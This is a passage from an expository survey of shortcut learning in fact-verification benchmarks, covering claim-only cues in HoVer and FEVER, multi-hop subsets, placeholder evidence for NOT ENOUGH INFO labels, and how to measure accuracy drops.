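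HoVer labels each claim either SUPPORTED or NOT-SUPPORTED. With three labels (SUPPORTED, REFUTED and NOT ENOUGH INFO), a second annotator matched the majority's choice for only 63% of 100 sampled claims. Jiang and colleagues therefore merged REFUTED and NOT ENOUGH INFO into NOT-SUPPORTED, which raised agreement to 90%.

### How much HoVer's claims give away

Jiang and colleagues trained one BERT model on the claims alone and another on the claims with gold evidence. The table shows both models' accuracy on the development set. The shares of SUPPORTED claims are calculated from the published dataset sizes.

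| Hops | Claim only | BERT, gold evidence | People, gold evidence | SUPPORTED in training | SUPPORTED in development | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.5% | 79.8% | 92.6% | 72% | 46% | 19.0 |
| 3 | 67.7% | 83.5% | 88.4% | 54% | 53% | 24.2 |
| 4 | 63.6% | 78.6% | 87.2% | 41% | 49% | 31.6 |
| All | 63.7% | 81.2% | 90.0% | 61% | 50% | |

Adding hops did not make it harder to predict the label from the claim alone. The claim-only model did worst on two-hop claims, where it was only 4 points better than giving every claim the more common label. It was 15 points better on three-hop claims and 13 points better on four-hop claims.

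The wording of HoVer's claims gives fewer clues to their labels than the wording of FEVER's. On HoVer, the claim alone yields 44% of the improvement over chance that BERT achieved with gold evidence (14 of 31 points), compared with about 70% for RoBERTa on FEVER with two labels. HoVer's limit on negation words may have contributed to this difference, but so may its merged label, NOT-SUPPORTED. That label includes claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes, and the wording of such claims gave few clues in FEVER either.

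Some of the remaining cues may come from the swapped names. One altered claim lists a film director's credits as Showtime, Failure to Launch and the person Steve Jaggi, and another puts the New York Times among the films. A model can detect these mismatches without any evidence. Jiang and colleagues don't count them, so their contribution to the 63.7% is unknown.

Claim length could be another cue. In the training set, 72% of two-hop claims are SUPPORTED but only 41% of four-hop claims are, and claims get longer with each hop. A model could therefore learn that short claims are usually supported and long ones usually aren't. In the development set, though, about half of the claims at every length are SUPPORTED.

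Suppose a model inferred the number of hops from a claim's length and always chose the more common training label for that number. It would label 63.5% of the training claims correctly, compared with 60.7% for always answering SUPPORTED. On the development claims, it would score 50.4%. Length therefore can't explain why the claim-only model beats chance, but it might explain why that model does worst on two-hop claims, where it would answer SUPPORTED too often. Counting the model's answers for each number of hops would test this hypothesis, as would retraining on a balanced set.

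### Right labels with part of the evidence

The 81.2% assumes perfect retrieval. With retrieved evidence, BERT labelled 73.7% of the development claims correctly. The system both chose the correct label and found at least one gold sentence from every needed article for only 14.5% of the claims, whereas people did both for 81% of a sample of 100. About four in five of the system's correct labels therefore came without evidence from every needed article.

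Some of these labels are legitimate. One contradiction can be enough to make a claim NOT-SUPPORTED, but a claim is SUPPORTED only if every part of it holds, as with the conjunctions in the FEVER 2.0 competition.

This allows a rough minimum for unjustified successes. Half of the development claims are NOT-SUPPORTED. Even if the system got all of these right, its correct SUPPORTED labels must have covered at least $73.7 - 50 = 23.7\%$ of the set. At most 14.5% of the set had both a correct label and complete evidence. The system therefore labelled at least 9.2% of the set SUPPORTED, correctly, with evidence missing, which is 18% of all the supported claims. The true share is probably much higher, since no system gets every NOT-SUPPORTED claim right. BERT may have used cues in the claim or facts it had stored, or treated the missing part as true because the rest was. (Occasionally another sentence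 may have filled the gap.)

A verifier trained on gold evidence and tested on retrieved evidence labeled 67.6% of claims correctly, and 14.9% of claims had both a correct label and complete evidence. The 73.7% version seems to have trained on retrieved evidence. If so, training on incomplete evidence raised label accuracy by 6 points without improving results where the evidence was complete. Tests that withhold a hop, such as one on HoVer in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), address this more directly.

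HoVer is still in use, for instance in *ReflectFact* (2026), and newer results don't show a steep decline with more hops. *Reasoning Paths as Signals* (2025) compares DeBERTa, a successor to BERT that it classes as a one-hop model, with a multi-hop model called CO-GAT:

| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 72.94% | 71.67% | 70.34% |
| CO-GAT | 77.85% | 76.40% | 75.11% |

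CO-GAT leads by just under 5 points at every number of hops. If the lead came from connecting facts better, it should probably grow with the number of facts to connect. The paper's own model does show some growth, beating the strongest competitor by about 1.5 points on two-hop and three-hop claims and by 3.1 points on four-hop claims.

### Why the multi-hop part of FEVER is not harder

In *Causal Walk*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhou (2024) created a multi-hop subset of FEVER, called FEVER-MH, by selecting the development claims with more than two pieces of evidence. They made a similar selection from Adversarial FEVER. All the verifiers were trained on ordinary FEVER claims. Both the training and test data exclude NEI claims, so guessing between the two remaining labels gives about 50% on FEVER.

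BERT-Concat processes the claim and all the evidence as one text. GEAR, KGAT and Transformer-XH have extra layers that pass information between evidence sentences. CICR and CLEVER are training methods meant to reduce reliance on biased cues, and their "graph" versions add connections between sentences. Causal Walk is Zhang and colleagues' own method, which bases the label on chains of evidence sentences.

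| System | FEVER | FEVER-MH | Adversarial FEVER | Adversarial FEVER-MH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Concat | 82.14% | 86.32% | 59.08% | 62.12% |
| GEAR | 86.58% | 87.04% | 57.81% | 63.36% |
| KGAT | 86.74% | 89.90% | 59.34% | 64.85% |
| Transformer-XH | 83.11% | 86.58% | 59.39% | 64.36% |
| CICR | 79.25% | 83.37% | 61.88% | 64.11% |
| CLEVER | 78.68% | 82.50% | 59.85% | 64.36% |
| CICR-graph | 87.38% | 91.53% | 59.21% | 65.84% |
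| CLEVER-graph | 86.24% | 89.99% | 59.47% | 64.60% |
| Causal Walk | 90.19% | 92.88% | 62.13% | 67.08% |

Every system scored higher on the multi-hop claims, in both the ordinary and the adversarial set. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this.

The most likely reason is that some claims with several pieces of evidence need only one of them. FEVER's gold evidence can include several sentences that are each sufficient on their own. For example, several sentences may each show that someone is an actor. If Zhang and colleagues counted all of them, they included a claim about that person's job in FEVER-MH even though one sentence is enough to check it. Such claims should be easier than average, because a verifier that misses one useful sentence can still use the others.

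The published scores suggest that something like this happened. The scores on Adversarial FEVER-MH match whole numbers of correct answers if the set has 404 claims. Nearly all the scores on the full adversarial set do so if it has 787, slightly more than the 766 in the version other papers use. About half of the adversarial claims would then have more than two pieces of evidence. Many of these claims are rewritten from FEVER, where fewer than one in five claims need even two sentences of evidence, so it is hard to believe that half of the adversarial claims need three.

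The mix of labels could also affect the scores. Without NEI, SUPPORTS makes up 73% of FEVER's training claims, so verifiers may be better at recognising it. A verifier that got 95% of SUPPORTS claims and 70% of REFUTES claims right would score 82.5% on a balanced test and 86.3% on a test with 65% SUPPORTS. These figures are close to BERT-Concat's two scores. Zhang and colleagues don't give the label counts for FEVER-MH, so this remains a possibility.

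Claims that really need several sentences of evidence are much harder, at least for a system that has to search for those sentences. Hidey and colleagues report that an earlier system of theirs found all the evidence for 86% of FEVER claims that need one sentence, 17% of those that need two, and 3% of those that need three or more.

All six systems that connect sentences have smaller leads over BERT-Concat on FEVER-MH than on FEVER. GEAR's lead falls from 4.4 points to 0.7 and Causal Walk's from 8.1 to 6.6. The other four leads also shrink, though CICR-graph's does so only slightly. If these systems were especially good at combining evidence, their leads should have grown. The comparison is therefore evidence against Zhang and colleagues' claim that the FEVER-MH scores of GEAR, KGAT and Causal Walk prove such models are good at multi-hop reasoning.

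Having more evidence didn't protect the systems from adversarial claims either. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points from FEVER to Adversarial FEVER, and by 18 to 26 points between their multi-hop subsets.

### Political claims

PolitiHop avoids the problem of alternative evidence by separately recording each set of sentences that together justify a verdict. Ostrowski and colleagues took 500 claims that PolitiFact had checked, and annotators picked the sets from PolitiFact's article on each claim. The sets average almost three sentences.

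On PolitiHop, accuracy was lower for claims that needed more evidence sentences. Transformer-XH labelled 76.8% of development examples correctly when the evidence set had one or two sentences, and 66.1% when it had three or more. With only 141 examples, that difference could be due to chance.

Scores on the test set are hard to interpret because its labels are imbalanced. Always answering "false" on its 200 claims scores 75.0%. In the full-article setting, the best version of Transformer-XH scored 80.5% but found a complete evidence set for only 24.5% of the claims.

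Three altered versions try to expose shortcuts:

- In *Adversarial PolitiHop*, Ostrowski and colleagues replaced the irrelevant sentences with sentences from other articles that mention the same people or organisations as the evidence.
- In *Hard PolitiHop*, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write a similar but separate claim, along with evidence that gives it the opposite label. This evidence then replaced the irrelevant sentences of the original claim, whose own label stayed the same.
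- *Symmetric PolitiHop* keeps only true and false claims and adds GPT-4's claims to the originals as test examples. In a second form, both claims come with the same combined evidence.

The results of Zhang and colleagues are below. They tested four systems on the symmetric set, and the column before it gives the same systems' scores on the original claims with two labels:

| System | PolitiHop | Adversarial | Hard | Two labels | Symmetric | Symmetric, shared evidence |
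|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Concat | 76.00% | 74.50% | 71.50% | | | |
| GEAR | 75.50% | 75.00% | 73.50% | 89.47% | 51.17% | 50.88% |
| KGAT | 77.00% | 74.50% | 74.00% | | | |
| Transformer-XH | 75.50% | 77.00% | 72.34% | | | |
| CICR | 76.00% | 74.50% | 75.00% | | | |
| CLEVER | 76.00% | 76.00% | 73.00% | | | |
| CICR-graph | 78.00% | 77.50% | 76.50% | 87.72% | 51.75% | 50.58% |
| CLEVER-graph | 78.00% | 76.50% | 75.50% | 86.55% | 52.05% | 53.22% |
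| Causal Walk | 80.00% | 79.00% | 79.00% | 88.30% | 57.02% | 54.09% |

All the scores in the first three columns are within 5 points of what "false" every time would achieve, and each has a standard error of about 3 points. A system that ignored both claim and evidence would look perfectly robust here, because neither alteration changes the labels. (Transformer-XH's 72.34% isn't even possible with 200 claims. It equals 102 out of 141, so it may come from the development set.)

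GEAR's score fell from 89.5% to 51.2% on the symmetric set, but this may not be strong evidence of a shortcut, because a system that always answered "false" would fall by almost the same amount. The two-label scores before the change are consistent with a set of 171 claims, of which about 150 are false, so that system would score about 88% on them. GPT-4's claims have the opposite labels, so it would score 50% on the symmetric set.

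That doesn't mean GEAR did so, but it does mean that its 89.5% was never evidence that it could verify claims, and that the fall in its score doesn't show what it relied on instead. Zhang and colleagues point out one candidate, a stock sentence beginning "The post was flagged as part", which occurs 85 times in PolitiHop's training set and mostly appears with the label REFUTES. GPT-4's sentences may also read differently from PolitiFact's. Causal Walk's 57.0% is the only score on the symmetric set clearly above chance, and it falls to 54.1% when the two claims share their evidence.

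The name "symmetric" is also a little misleading because each claim here has only one label, unlike the claims in Schuster and colleagues' set. A claim-only classifier could therefore in principle do well by using differences between true and false claims.

### Adding a second article to FEVER claims

Hidey and colleagues made sure their multi-hop claims needed a second article. They took FEVER claims whose evidence mentions another entity and added a detail from that entity's own article. For example, they extended a claim that The Nice Guys is a 2016 action comedy by adding that its director is a Danish screenwriter known for Lethal Weapon. To check this, a system has to learn from one article that Shane Black directed the film, and then read about Black in another.

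They also wrote claims that require comparing dates across pages, such as the claim that the first governor of the Indiana Territory lived to see it become a state. To check it, a system has to identify the governor as William Henry Harrison and compare the year he died (1841) with the year Indiana joined the Union (1816).

Claims that need several pieces of evidence were among the hardest in the FEVER 2.0 competition. Systems averaged a FEVER score of 12% on multi-hop claims labelled SUPPORTS and 7% on those labelled REFUTES. They averaged 2% on date comparisons with these labels.

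Low scores like these could be due to retrieval alone. Hidey and colleagues' comparison of their earlier and improved systems is more informative, because the improved one found more evidence and still gave fewer correct labels. The percentages they report correspond to these counts, out of 86 multi-hop claims:

| | Earlier system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence found | 25 | 39 |
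| Correct label | 48 | 29 |
| Correct label with complete evidence | 17 | 15 |
| Correct label without complete evidence | 31 | 14 |

Hidey and colleagues suspect that the model learned a bias in the claims or labels instead of the relation between claim and evidence. The counts fit a simple version of this, which could also explain the improved system's gains on conjunctions and unverifiable additions: it may just have answered NEI more often. That would cost it correct labels here, because none of the 86 claims seems to be NEI. (The share of evidence found is also out of 86, and it leaves out NEI claims.)

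Most of the lost labels never had complete evidence behind them, so some of the earlier system's lead probably came from luck or cues. But the improved system also did worse when it had the evidence, labeling 15 of 39 such claims correctly, compared with 17 of 25 for the earlier system.

Reasoning was clearly part of the problem in the date comparisons. Each system labelled only one of 30 such claims correctly. One claim says that the MVP of the 1976 Canada Cup was born before the first tournament. The improved system found the pages on Bobby Orr and the 1976 Canada Cup but could not recognize that 1948, the year Orr was born, comes before 1976.

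### Disconnected reasoning

Even a system that finds every needed fact and gives the right label may not have connected the facts. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, call this *disconnected reasoning*. In an example from *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), a model is asked which country became independent when World War II ended. It reads only that Korea became independent in 1945, and it answers "Korea". The passage doesn't say when the war ended. The model picked Korea because it was the only country that matched the part of the question about becoming independent.

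Trivedi and colleagues turned the idea into a test. Let $C$ be all the passages supplied with a question and $F$ the facts needed to answer it. They split $F$ into two non-empty parts, $F_1$ and $F_2$, run the model once on $C$ without $F_1$ and once on $C$ without $F_2$, and keep the answer the model was more confident about. If that answer is correct, the model could have answered without connecting $F_1$ to $F_2$. With $n$ facts there are $2^{n-1}-1$ ways to split them, and a correct answer on any one split is enough to show that the model could have answered without connecting all the facts.

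On HotpotQA, the language model XLNet had an F1 score of 71.9, a measure of how much the words in its answers overlap with those in the correct ones. Only 17.5 of these points remained after Trivedi and colleagues subtracted what it could score by disconnected reasoning, which means answering without combining the pieces of evidence. A much simpler network kept about as many points, so most of XLNet's advantage came from being better at disconnected reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the test may be too harsh on models that already know a missing fact.

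The same thing can happen with claims. One HoVer claim is that the film Shanghai Noon was the first by an American director whose other credits include Showtime, Failure to Launch and Marmaduke. A verifier could find that Shanghai Noon was somebody's first film, find separately that an American named Tom Dey has those credits, and answer SUPPORTED without checking that Dey directed Shanghai Noon. In an altered version, the director is Danish. A verifier can use the credits to find Dey's page, see there that he is American, and reject the claim without opening the page on Shanghai Noon.

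This shortcut differs from reacting to a give-away phrase in the claim, because the verifier does read the evidence. A claim-only classifier can't detect it, and balancing phrases across labels won't prevent it.

Trivedi and colleagues' test would need changes to measure disconnected reasoning in claim verification, because a model could often pass it by guessing. HotpotQA's answers are mostly names and phrases, which are hard to guess. HoVer has only two labels, so a model that guessed independently each time would pass any one split half the time. A four-hop claim has seven possible splits, so the model would pass at least one with probability $1 - (1/2)^7$, or about 99%. A more suitable test would remove a needed fact and check whether the verifier stops answering SUPPORTED.

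## Can a model also take shortcuts through the evidence it is given?

A verifier that uses its evidence can still pick a label for the wrong reason, because the evidence may contain its own cues. NEI is the label most exposed to this, since it has no gold evidence in FEVER. According to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), the data files have null entries where the page and sentence would be. Anyone who trains a verifier on all three labels therefore has to supply something in their place.

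The choice of evidence for NEI claims affects what the model learns. If the evidence is always blank, the model only has to detect the blank. If it is a random passage, the model only has to detect that the claim and the passage are about different things. If it is a *near miss*, a passage that is about the claim's subject but doesn't settle the claim, the model has to check whether the needed fact is there to label the claim correctly.

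Thorne and colleagues saw the effect in their first experiments on FEVER. With gold evidence, their verifier scored 88.0% when each NEI claim was paired with a random Wikipedia sentence, and 80.8% when the sentence came from the page closest to the claim. In the full pipeline, the verifier trained on random sentences did worse, with a label accuracy of 50.4% against 52.1%. The search returns related sentences even for NEI claims, and that verifier often mistook them for support or refutation. The gap in FEVER score was wider (23.5% against 32.6%), probably because that verifier gave fewer correct NEI answers, which need no evidence.

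Later researchers sometimes use substitute evidence that someone else made. The system in *AMREx* (2024), for instance, uses a modified copy of FEVER that already includes evidence for NEI claims.

### Changing only the insufficient evidence

Qiu, Han and Huang studied these substitutes systematically in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*. Their protocol, NEI-CAP, sorts NEI examples into families by how someone constructed the evidence:

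| Family | Evidence that comes with the NEI claim |
|---|---|
| Placeholder | a fixed marker that stands for "no evidence" |
| Random irrelevant | text from unrelated claims or documents |
| Position-biased | inconclusive sentences from predictable places in a document |
| BM25 near miss | text that BM25, a keyword search method, ranks highly but that doesn't settle the claim |
| Cited non-rationale | text from a paper cited for the claim, but not the part that settles it |
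| Same-document | inconclusive text from the document that contains the real evidence |
| Fixed-claim | inconclusive text for a claim that also appears with conclusive evidence |
| Missing hop | multi-hop evidence with one needed fact removed |

The main experiment used the first five families and SciFact, a dataset of expert-written scientific claims with evidence from research abstracts. Every version of the test set had 76 SUPPORTS, 40 REFUTES and 61 NEI examples, and only the NEI evidence differed. Qiu and colleagues trained the language model DeBERTa on one version at a time and tested it on all five. They also trained it on three mixtures: the first three families ("easy"), the two kinds of near miss ("hard"), and all five ("balanced").

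The table gives F1 scores for the NEI label. F1 combines precision (the share of NEI answers that are right) with recall (the share of NEI examples that the model labels correctly), and is 1 only if both are perfect. The last column gives recall on 54 manually checked near misses.

| NEI evidence in training | Placeholder | Random | Position | BM25 | Cited | Checked near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
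| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 0.063 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random irrelevant | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.445 | 0.294 | 0.216 |
| BM25 near miss | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.561 | 0.691 |
| Cited non-rationale | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.768 | 0.508 | 0.578 | 0.679 |
| Easy mixture | 0.989 | 0.960 | 0.989 | 0.379 | 0.273 | 0.178 |
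| Hard mixture | 0.754 | 0.694 | 0.729 | 0.662 | 0.652 | 0.770 |
| Balanced mixture | 0.903 | 0.901 | 0.903 | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.915 |

After placeholder training, DeBERTa, RoBERTa and SciBERT (a version of BERT for scientific text) recognised every placeholder but no near misses. With five random seeds per model, all 15 runs scored 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on both kinds of near miss. On the checked near misses, DeBERTa confidently rejected NEI, giving it an average probability of 1.3%, and answered SUPPORTS 87% of the time.

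Placeholder and position-biased training produced similar results, even though they are supposed to teach different shortcuts. The length of the evidence is a likely reason. The placeholder is two tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The published averages imply that position-biased evidence has about 22 tokens, compared with about 265 for SUPPORTS and REFUTES examples and at least 180 for the other three families. A model that answered NEI whenever the evidence was short would do well on both versions and fail on the other three.

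This would also explain an apparent exception. Placeholder-trained DeBERTa recognised 90% of same-document examples as insufficient, although people had confirmed that these were hard cases. But same-document evidence averages only 24 tokens. Position-biased training gave perfect recall on it with all three models, yet when RoBERTa and SciBERT received evidence that did settle the same claims, they gave the right label less than 1% of the time. (Placeholder-trained RoBERTa recognised 53% of the same-document examples and SciBERT none, so the models didn't all learn the same cutoff.)

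Mixing the easy families helped very little with near misses. The balanced mixture did best, even beating the hard mixture on near misses. That may be partly because it combined more versions of the data and so had more examples. It still scored about 0.1 lower on near misses than on the easy families, so an average over all NEI examples would depend on how many of each kind the test contained.

The 54 checked cases came from a sample of 250 near misses. Two annotators examined the sample and found that 27 cases actually supported or refuted the claim. They judged 195 of the other 223 to be hard, and 54 of those belonged to claims held out for testing. That is enough cases to distinguish a recall of 0 from one of 0.69, but too few to distinguish 0.68 from 0.69. The sample also favoured hard cases, so it doesn't show how often a deployed verifier would encounter them.

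### FEVER and HoVer

Qiu and colleagues ran smaller experiments on FEVER and HoVer, without checking the NEI examples by hand. On FEVER they used simple classifiers based on word counts or on text length and overlap. A word-count classifier trained on placeholders scored 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on near misses. But the same kind of classifier scored only 0.373 on near misses even when it was trained on them. Since it could hardly do the task with either kind of training, its score of zero is little evidence of how neural verifiers would behave on FEVER.

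The HoVer experiment removes one needed fact from the evidence, so SUPPORTS is no longer justified. The placeholder-trained model never answered NEI and still answered SUPPORTS in 43% of these cases. For example, it gave SUPPORTS a probability of 98% for the claim that Brett Herron's rugby team competes in the Pro14 and the European Rugby Champions Cup, despite a missing supporting fact. After training on examples with a missing hop, the model answered NEI for 76% of such cases and SUPPORTS for 10%. Some of that improvement could come from the model using the unusually short evidence as a cue.

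### Fine-tuning can remove a skill

The encoders in the SciFact experiment had to learn the whole task from the training examples. A large language model can attempt it from instructions alone, so Qiu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They tested it before and after fine-tuning it on 831 SciFact examples, 294 of them NEI. Each time, they changed only the NEI evidence and kept the claims and labels the same. Each pair in the last column is one claim presented once with conclusive evidence and once with inconclusive evidence.

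| Fine-tuning | NEI F1, placeholders | NEI F1, near misses | Recall, 54 checked cases | Both halves of a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.963 | 53.5% |
| Placeholder only | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 12.6% |
| Hard mixture | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.900 | 65.3% |
| Balanced mixture | 0.955 | 0.817 | 0.856 | 65.4% |

A few hundred fine-tuning examples with only uninformative placeholders as evidence were enough to replace Qwen's fairly good way of judging evidence with a useless one. Before fine-tuning, Qwen recognised 52 of the 54 checked near misses. Afterwards, it recognised about 3 in 270 attempts (54 cases with each of five seeds).

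The starting recall of 0.963 is slightly inflated because the untuned model answered NEI too often. NEI made up 45% of its answers, compared with 35% of the examples. Balanced fine-tuning corrected this, lowering recall on the checked cases but improving the labels overall. The collapse has been measured in only one language model. Qiu and colleagues also considered Llama-3.1-8B, but its answers depended too much on the order of the labels in the prompt.

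### Blank evidence in biomedical datasets

Some researchers train models on examples with blank evidence, so the experiments with placeholders are less artificial than they might seem. Kumar (2026) points out in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* that SciFact users commonly give the model the sentences that annotators marked as evidence. NEI claims have no such sentences. In Kumar's training set, the evidence field was empty in all 243 NEI examples and contained text in all 765 SUPPORTS and REFUTES examples.

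Kumar fine-tuned three language models and BioLinkBERT, a BERT-style model for biomedical text, on this data. All four got a perfect F1 for NEI on SciFact's test examples, where the evidence fields for NEI are also empty. Kumar then tested them on HealthVer, a dataset of health claims in which NEI examples have real but inconclusive evidence. BioLinkBERT labelled 1 of 727 NEI examples correctly and 647 as SUPPORTS. The language models did somewhat better, with F1 scores for NEI between 8% and 27.5%, but GPT-4o scored 63.1% without fine-tuning.

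The shortcut is therefore in SciFact, at least when people use it this way, and not in HealthVer. It also changes which model looks best. Fine-tuned Mistral-7B beat GPT-4o on SciFact, with an average F1 across the three labels of 88.4% to GPT-4o's 85.6%. On SUPPORTS and REFUTES alone, GPT-4o led by about 87% to 83%.

Kumar argues that the datasets' different subject matter can't explain the collapse, because models trained on HealthVer still reached NEI scores of 47% to 74% on SciFact. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because SciFact's NEI test examples are blank and so never require a model to recognise related evidence as insufficient. BioLinkBERT's near-total failure and the controlled results from NEI-CAP are better evidence that the blanks caused the collapse.

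### Removing part of the evidence

Another way to make evidence insufficient is to delete part of it. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC. They then took test examples that all three models labelled correctly and deleted either a whole sentence of the evidence or an optional part of one. The optional parts were prepositional phrases, subordinate clauses and modifiers (nouns, adjectives, adverbs, numbers and dates).

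For example, FEVER contains the claim that the film Colombiana came out on 1 October 2001, and the evidence gives the date as 1 October 2011. If the year is deleted from the evidence, the evidence no longer refutes the claim. Other deletions leave the evidence sufficient, so three annotators judged whether the remaining text in each example was still enough. Their agreement was high (Fleiss' kappa = 0.81).

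In 1,000 of the cases, all three models still treated the evidence as sufficient, but the annotators disagreed in 430 (43%). In another 1,000 cases, all three models judged that the evidence had become insufficient, and the annotators agreed in 972. The models' mistakes in these cases were mostly to accept insufficient evidence as sufficient. But Atanasova and colleagues deliberately chose equal numbers of cases in which the models agreed that the evidence was sufficient, agreed that it was insufficient, and disagreed, so the 43% is not the rate at which such models overlook missing evidence in general.

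The models detected 63% of the gaps left by removing dates but only 21% of those left by removing adverbs. When all three models judged HoVer evidence sufficient despite a missing sentence, annotators found it insufficient in 156 of 200 cases, compared with 55 of 200 when only a phrase was missing. On FEVER, the counts were 119 and 51.

A model could overlook a gap in the evidence because of a cue in the claim, a fact it has stored, or words that the claim and evidence share. One FEVER claim says that Atlantic Records originally released Celine Dion's album Unison. BERT answered SUPPORTS when given only a sentence with the album's original release date. That sentence repeats much of the claim but doesn't mention a record company.

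To narrow down the cause, Atanasova and colleagues removed all the evidence. Models trained on HoVer still chose a label other than NEI in 14% to 36% of cases, but models trained on FEVER or VitaminC did so in less than 4%. This rules out the simplest explanation for FEVER, that the models always ignore the evidence and label the claim alone. They could still have learned to follow the claim's wording whenever the evidence looks relevant, which a test with no evidence wouldn't reveal.

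They also replaced the evidence with another claim's evidence that shared many words with the original claim. FEVER-trained models correctly answered NEI 82% to 85% of the time, even though they often missed gaps in the right evidence. Adding examples with deleted evidence to the training data raised the models' F1 on the deletion test by 6 to 10 points, with no loss on ordinary FEVER claims.

### Sentences that reveal the verdict

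The wording of the evidence can also reveal whether the label is SUPPORTS or REFUTES. For example, Zhang and colleagues found a stock sentence beginning "The post was flagged as part" 85 times in PolitiHop's training set. A model could learn to answer REFUTES whenever it sees this sentence, without using the claim or the rest of the evidence.

The sentence is less informative than the count suggests. Ostrowski and colleagues made a separate training example from each sufficient set of evidence, and an article has 2.4 such sets on average, so the 85 occurrences may come from only about 35 articles. Also, 72% of the training claims are false, so even if every occurrence had the label REFUTES, the sentence would only raise the probability of that label from 72% to 100%.

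A broader problem is that the evidence can come from people who already knew the verdict. PolitiHop, for example, takes its evidence sentences from PolitiFact's fact-checking articles. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* classifies such evidence as leaked, because it wouldn't exist yet for a new claim.

Evidence from a web search can reveal the verdict too. In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021) used claims from the PolitiFact and Snopes parts of MultiFC, each with ten search result snippets, none of them from the website that had checked the claim. On PolitiFact claims, BERT scored highest when it was given only the snippets, with an average F1 of 0.359, compared with 0.282 from the claim alone and 0.292 from both.

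Hansen and colleagues conclude that models given both the claim and the evidence snippets exploit a signal in the evidence instead of reasoning. But their results suggest that BERT relied mainly on the claim, even though the snippets were more informative. Removing snippets from the BERT model that had both barely changed its score.

### Why a claim-only test misses these cues

The five versions in the SciFact experiment differed only in the evidence for NEI claims. A claim-only classifier never receives the evidence, so it would have scored the same on all five, but DeBERTa's F1 for NEI ranged from 0 to 1.

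An evidence-only classifier catches some of what a claim-only classifier misses:

| Cue | Claim-only classifier | Evidence-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "Did not" in the claim | finds it | misses it |
| Blank or unusually short evidence | misses it | finds it |
| Stock sentence in the evidence | misses it | finds it |
| Evidence about a different subject | misses it | misses it |
| Many words shared by claim and evidence | misses it | misses it |

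The last two cues appear only when the claim and evidence are considered together. A random passage may be good evidence for some other claim, so it looks normal by itself. Testing whether a model relies on mismatched subjects requires evidence that is about the right subject but insufficient. The symmetric test set can't test this because it has no NEI examples.

These cues may also inflate the measured benefit of evidence on FEVER. In Thorne and Vlachos's comparison, evidence raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 27 points with all three labels but by only 13 without NEI. Some of the 27 points may come from recognising the substitute evidence given for NEI claims, which is much easier than judging whether real evidence is enough to support or refute a claim.

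## How much of an accuracy drop is due to shortcuts?

The size of an accuracy drop is weak evidence of its cause. The first FEVER verifier, by Thorne and colleagues, lost almost 29 points of accuracy when it used retrieved evidence instead of gold evidence. BERT lost nearly as much, 27.9 points, between FEVER's development set and the new symmetric pairs, which involved no retrieval.

### Measuring the drop

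Let $A_0$ be a verifier's accuracy on the ordinary test and $A_1$ its accuracy on the changed test. BERT's scores were 86.2% and 58.3%.

- The *absolute drop* is $A_0 - A_1$, which is 27.9 points.
- The *relative drop* is $(A_0 - A_1)/A_0$, which is 32%.
- The *chance-adjusted drop* first rescales each score to $K = (A - c)/(1 - c)$, where $c$ is the chance level of that test. A guess then scores 0% and a perfect verifier 100%. The drop is $K_0 - K_1$.

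Both tests have two labels, so chance accuracy is 50%. BERT's rescaled score falls from 72.4% to 16.6%, a loss of more than three quarters of its advantage over chance.

The other possible zero point is the score of a claim-only classifier. That is 79.1% on FEVER for the RoBERTa of Thorne and Vlachos, and about 40.3% on the new pairs by the earlier formula, $(2-q)/3$. Using these scores as $c$ gives a very different picture:

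| Score that counts as zero | FEVER | New symmetric pairs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (raw accuracy) | 86.2% | 58.3% | 27.9 |
| Coin flip (50% on both) | 72.4% | 16.6% | 55.8 |
| Claim-only classifier (79.1% and 40.3%) | 34.0% | 30.2% | 3.8 |

On both tests, BERT with the evidence scored about a third of the way from a claim-only classifier's score to a perfect one (last row). It benefited from the evidence almost as much on the new pairs as on FEVER, but the cues in FEVER made it hard to see how small that benefit was.

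Chance levels also matter when comparing datasets. *FEVEROUS* (2021), which introduces a dataset whose evidence includes tables and sentences, reports 58% accuracy for a model given only the claim, close to FEVER's 62%. But always giving the most common label scores 56% on FEVEROUS and 33% on FEVER. Using the claim's wording therefore adds 2 points of accuracy on FEVEROUS and 29 on FEVER.

### What else changes

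Most variants of FEVER and related tests change several things at once:

| Test | Claim wording | Evidence | Labels | Retrieval | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric set, new pairs | one third old, two thirds new | two thirds written by hand | 53% SUPPORTS, no NEI | none | as in FEVER |
| VitaminC, real edits | new | sentences before and after an edit | 50% SUPPORTS | none | more comparing of numbers |
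| Adversarial FEVER, 766 claims | rewritten or new | ordinary Wikipedia | no NEI, mix varies by claim type | none | dates, conjunctions, several pages |
| FEVER 2.0 competition | rewritten or new | ordinary Wikipedia | one third NEI | full search | dates, conjunctions, several pages |
| FEVER-MH | unchanged | more than two pieces | no NEI | none | often no new ones |
| HoVer | new and longer | two to four articles | NEI merged with REFUTES | optional | combining facts |
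| PolitiHop | real political claims | PolitiFact articles | 75% false | choosing sentences in one article | combining sentences |

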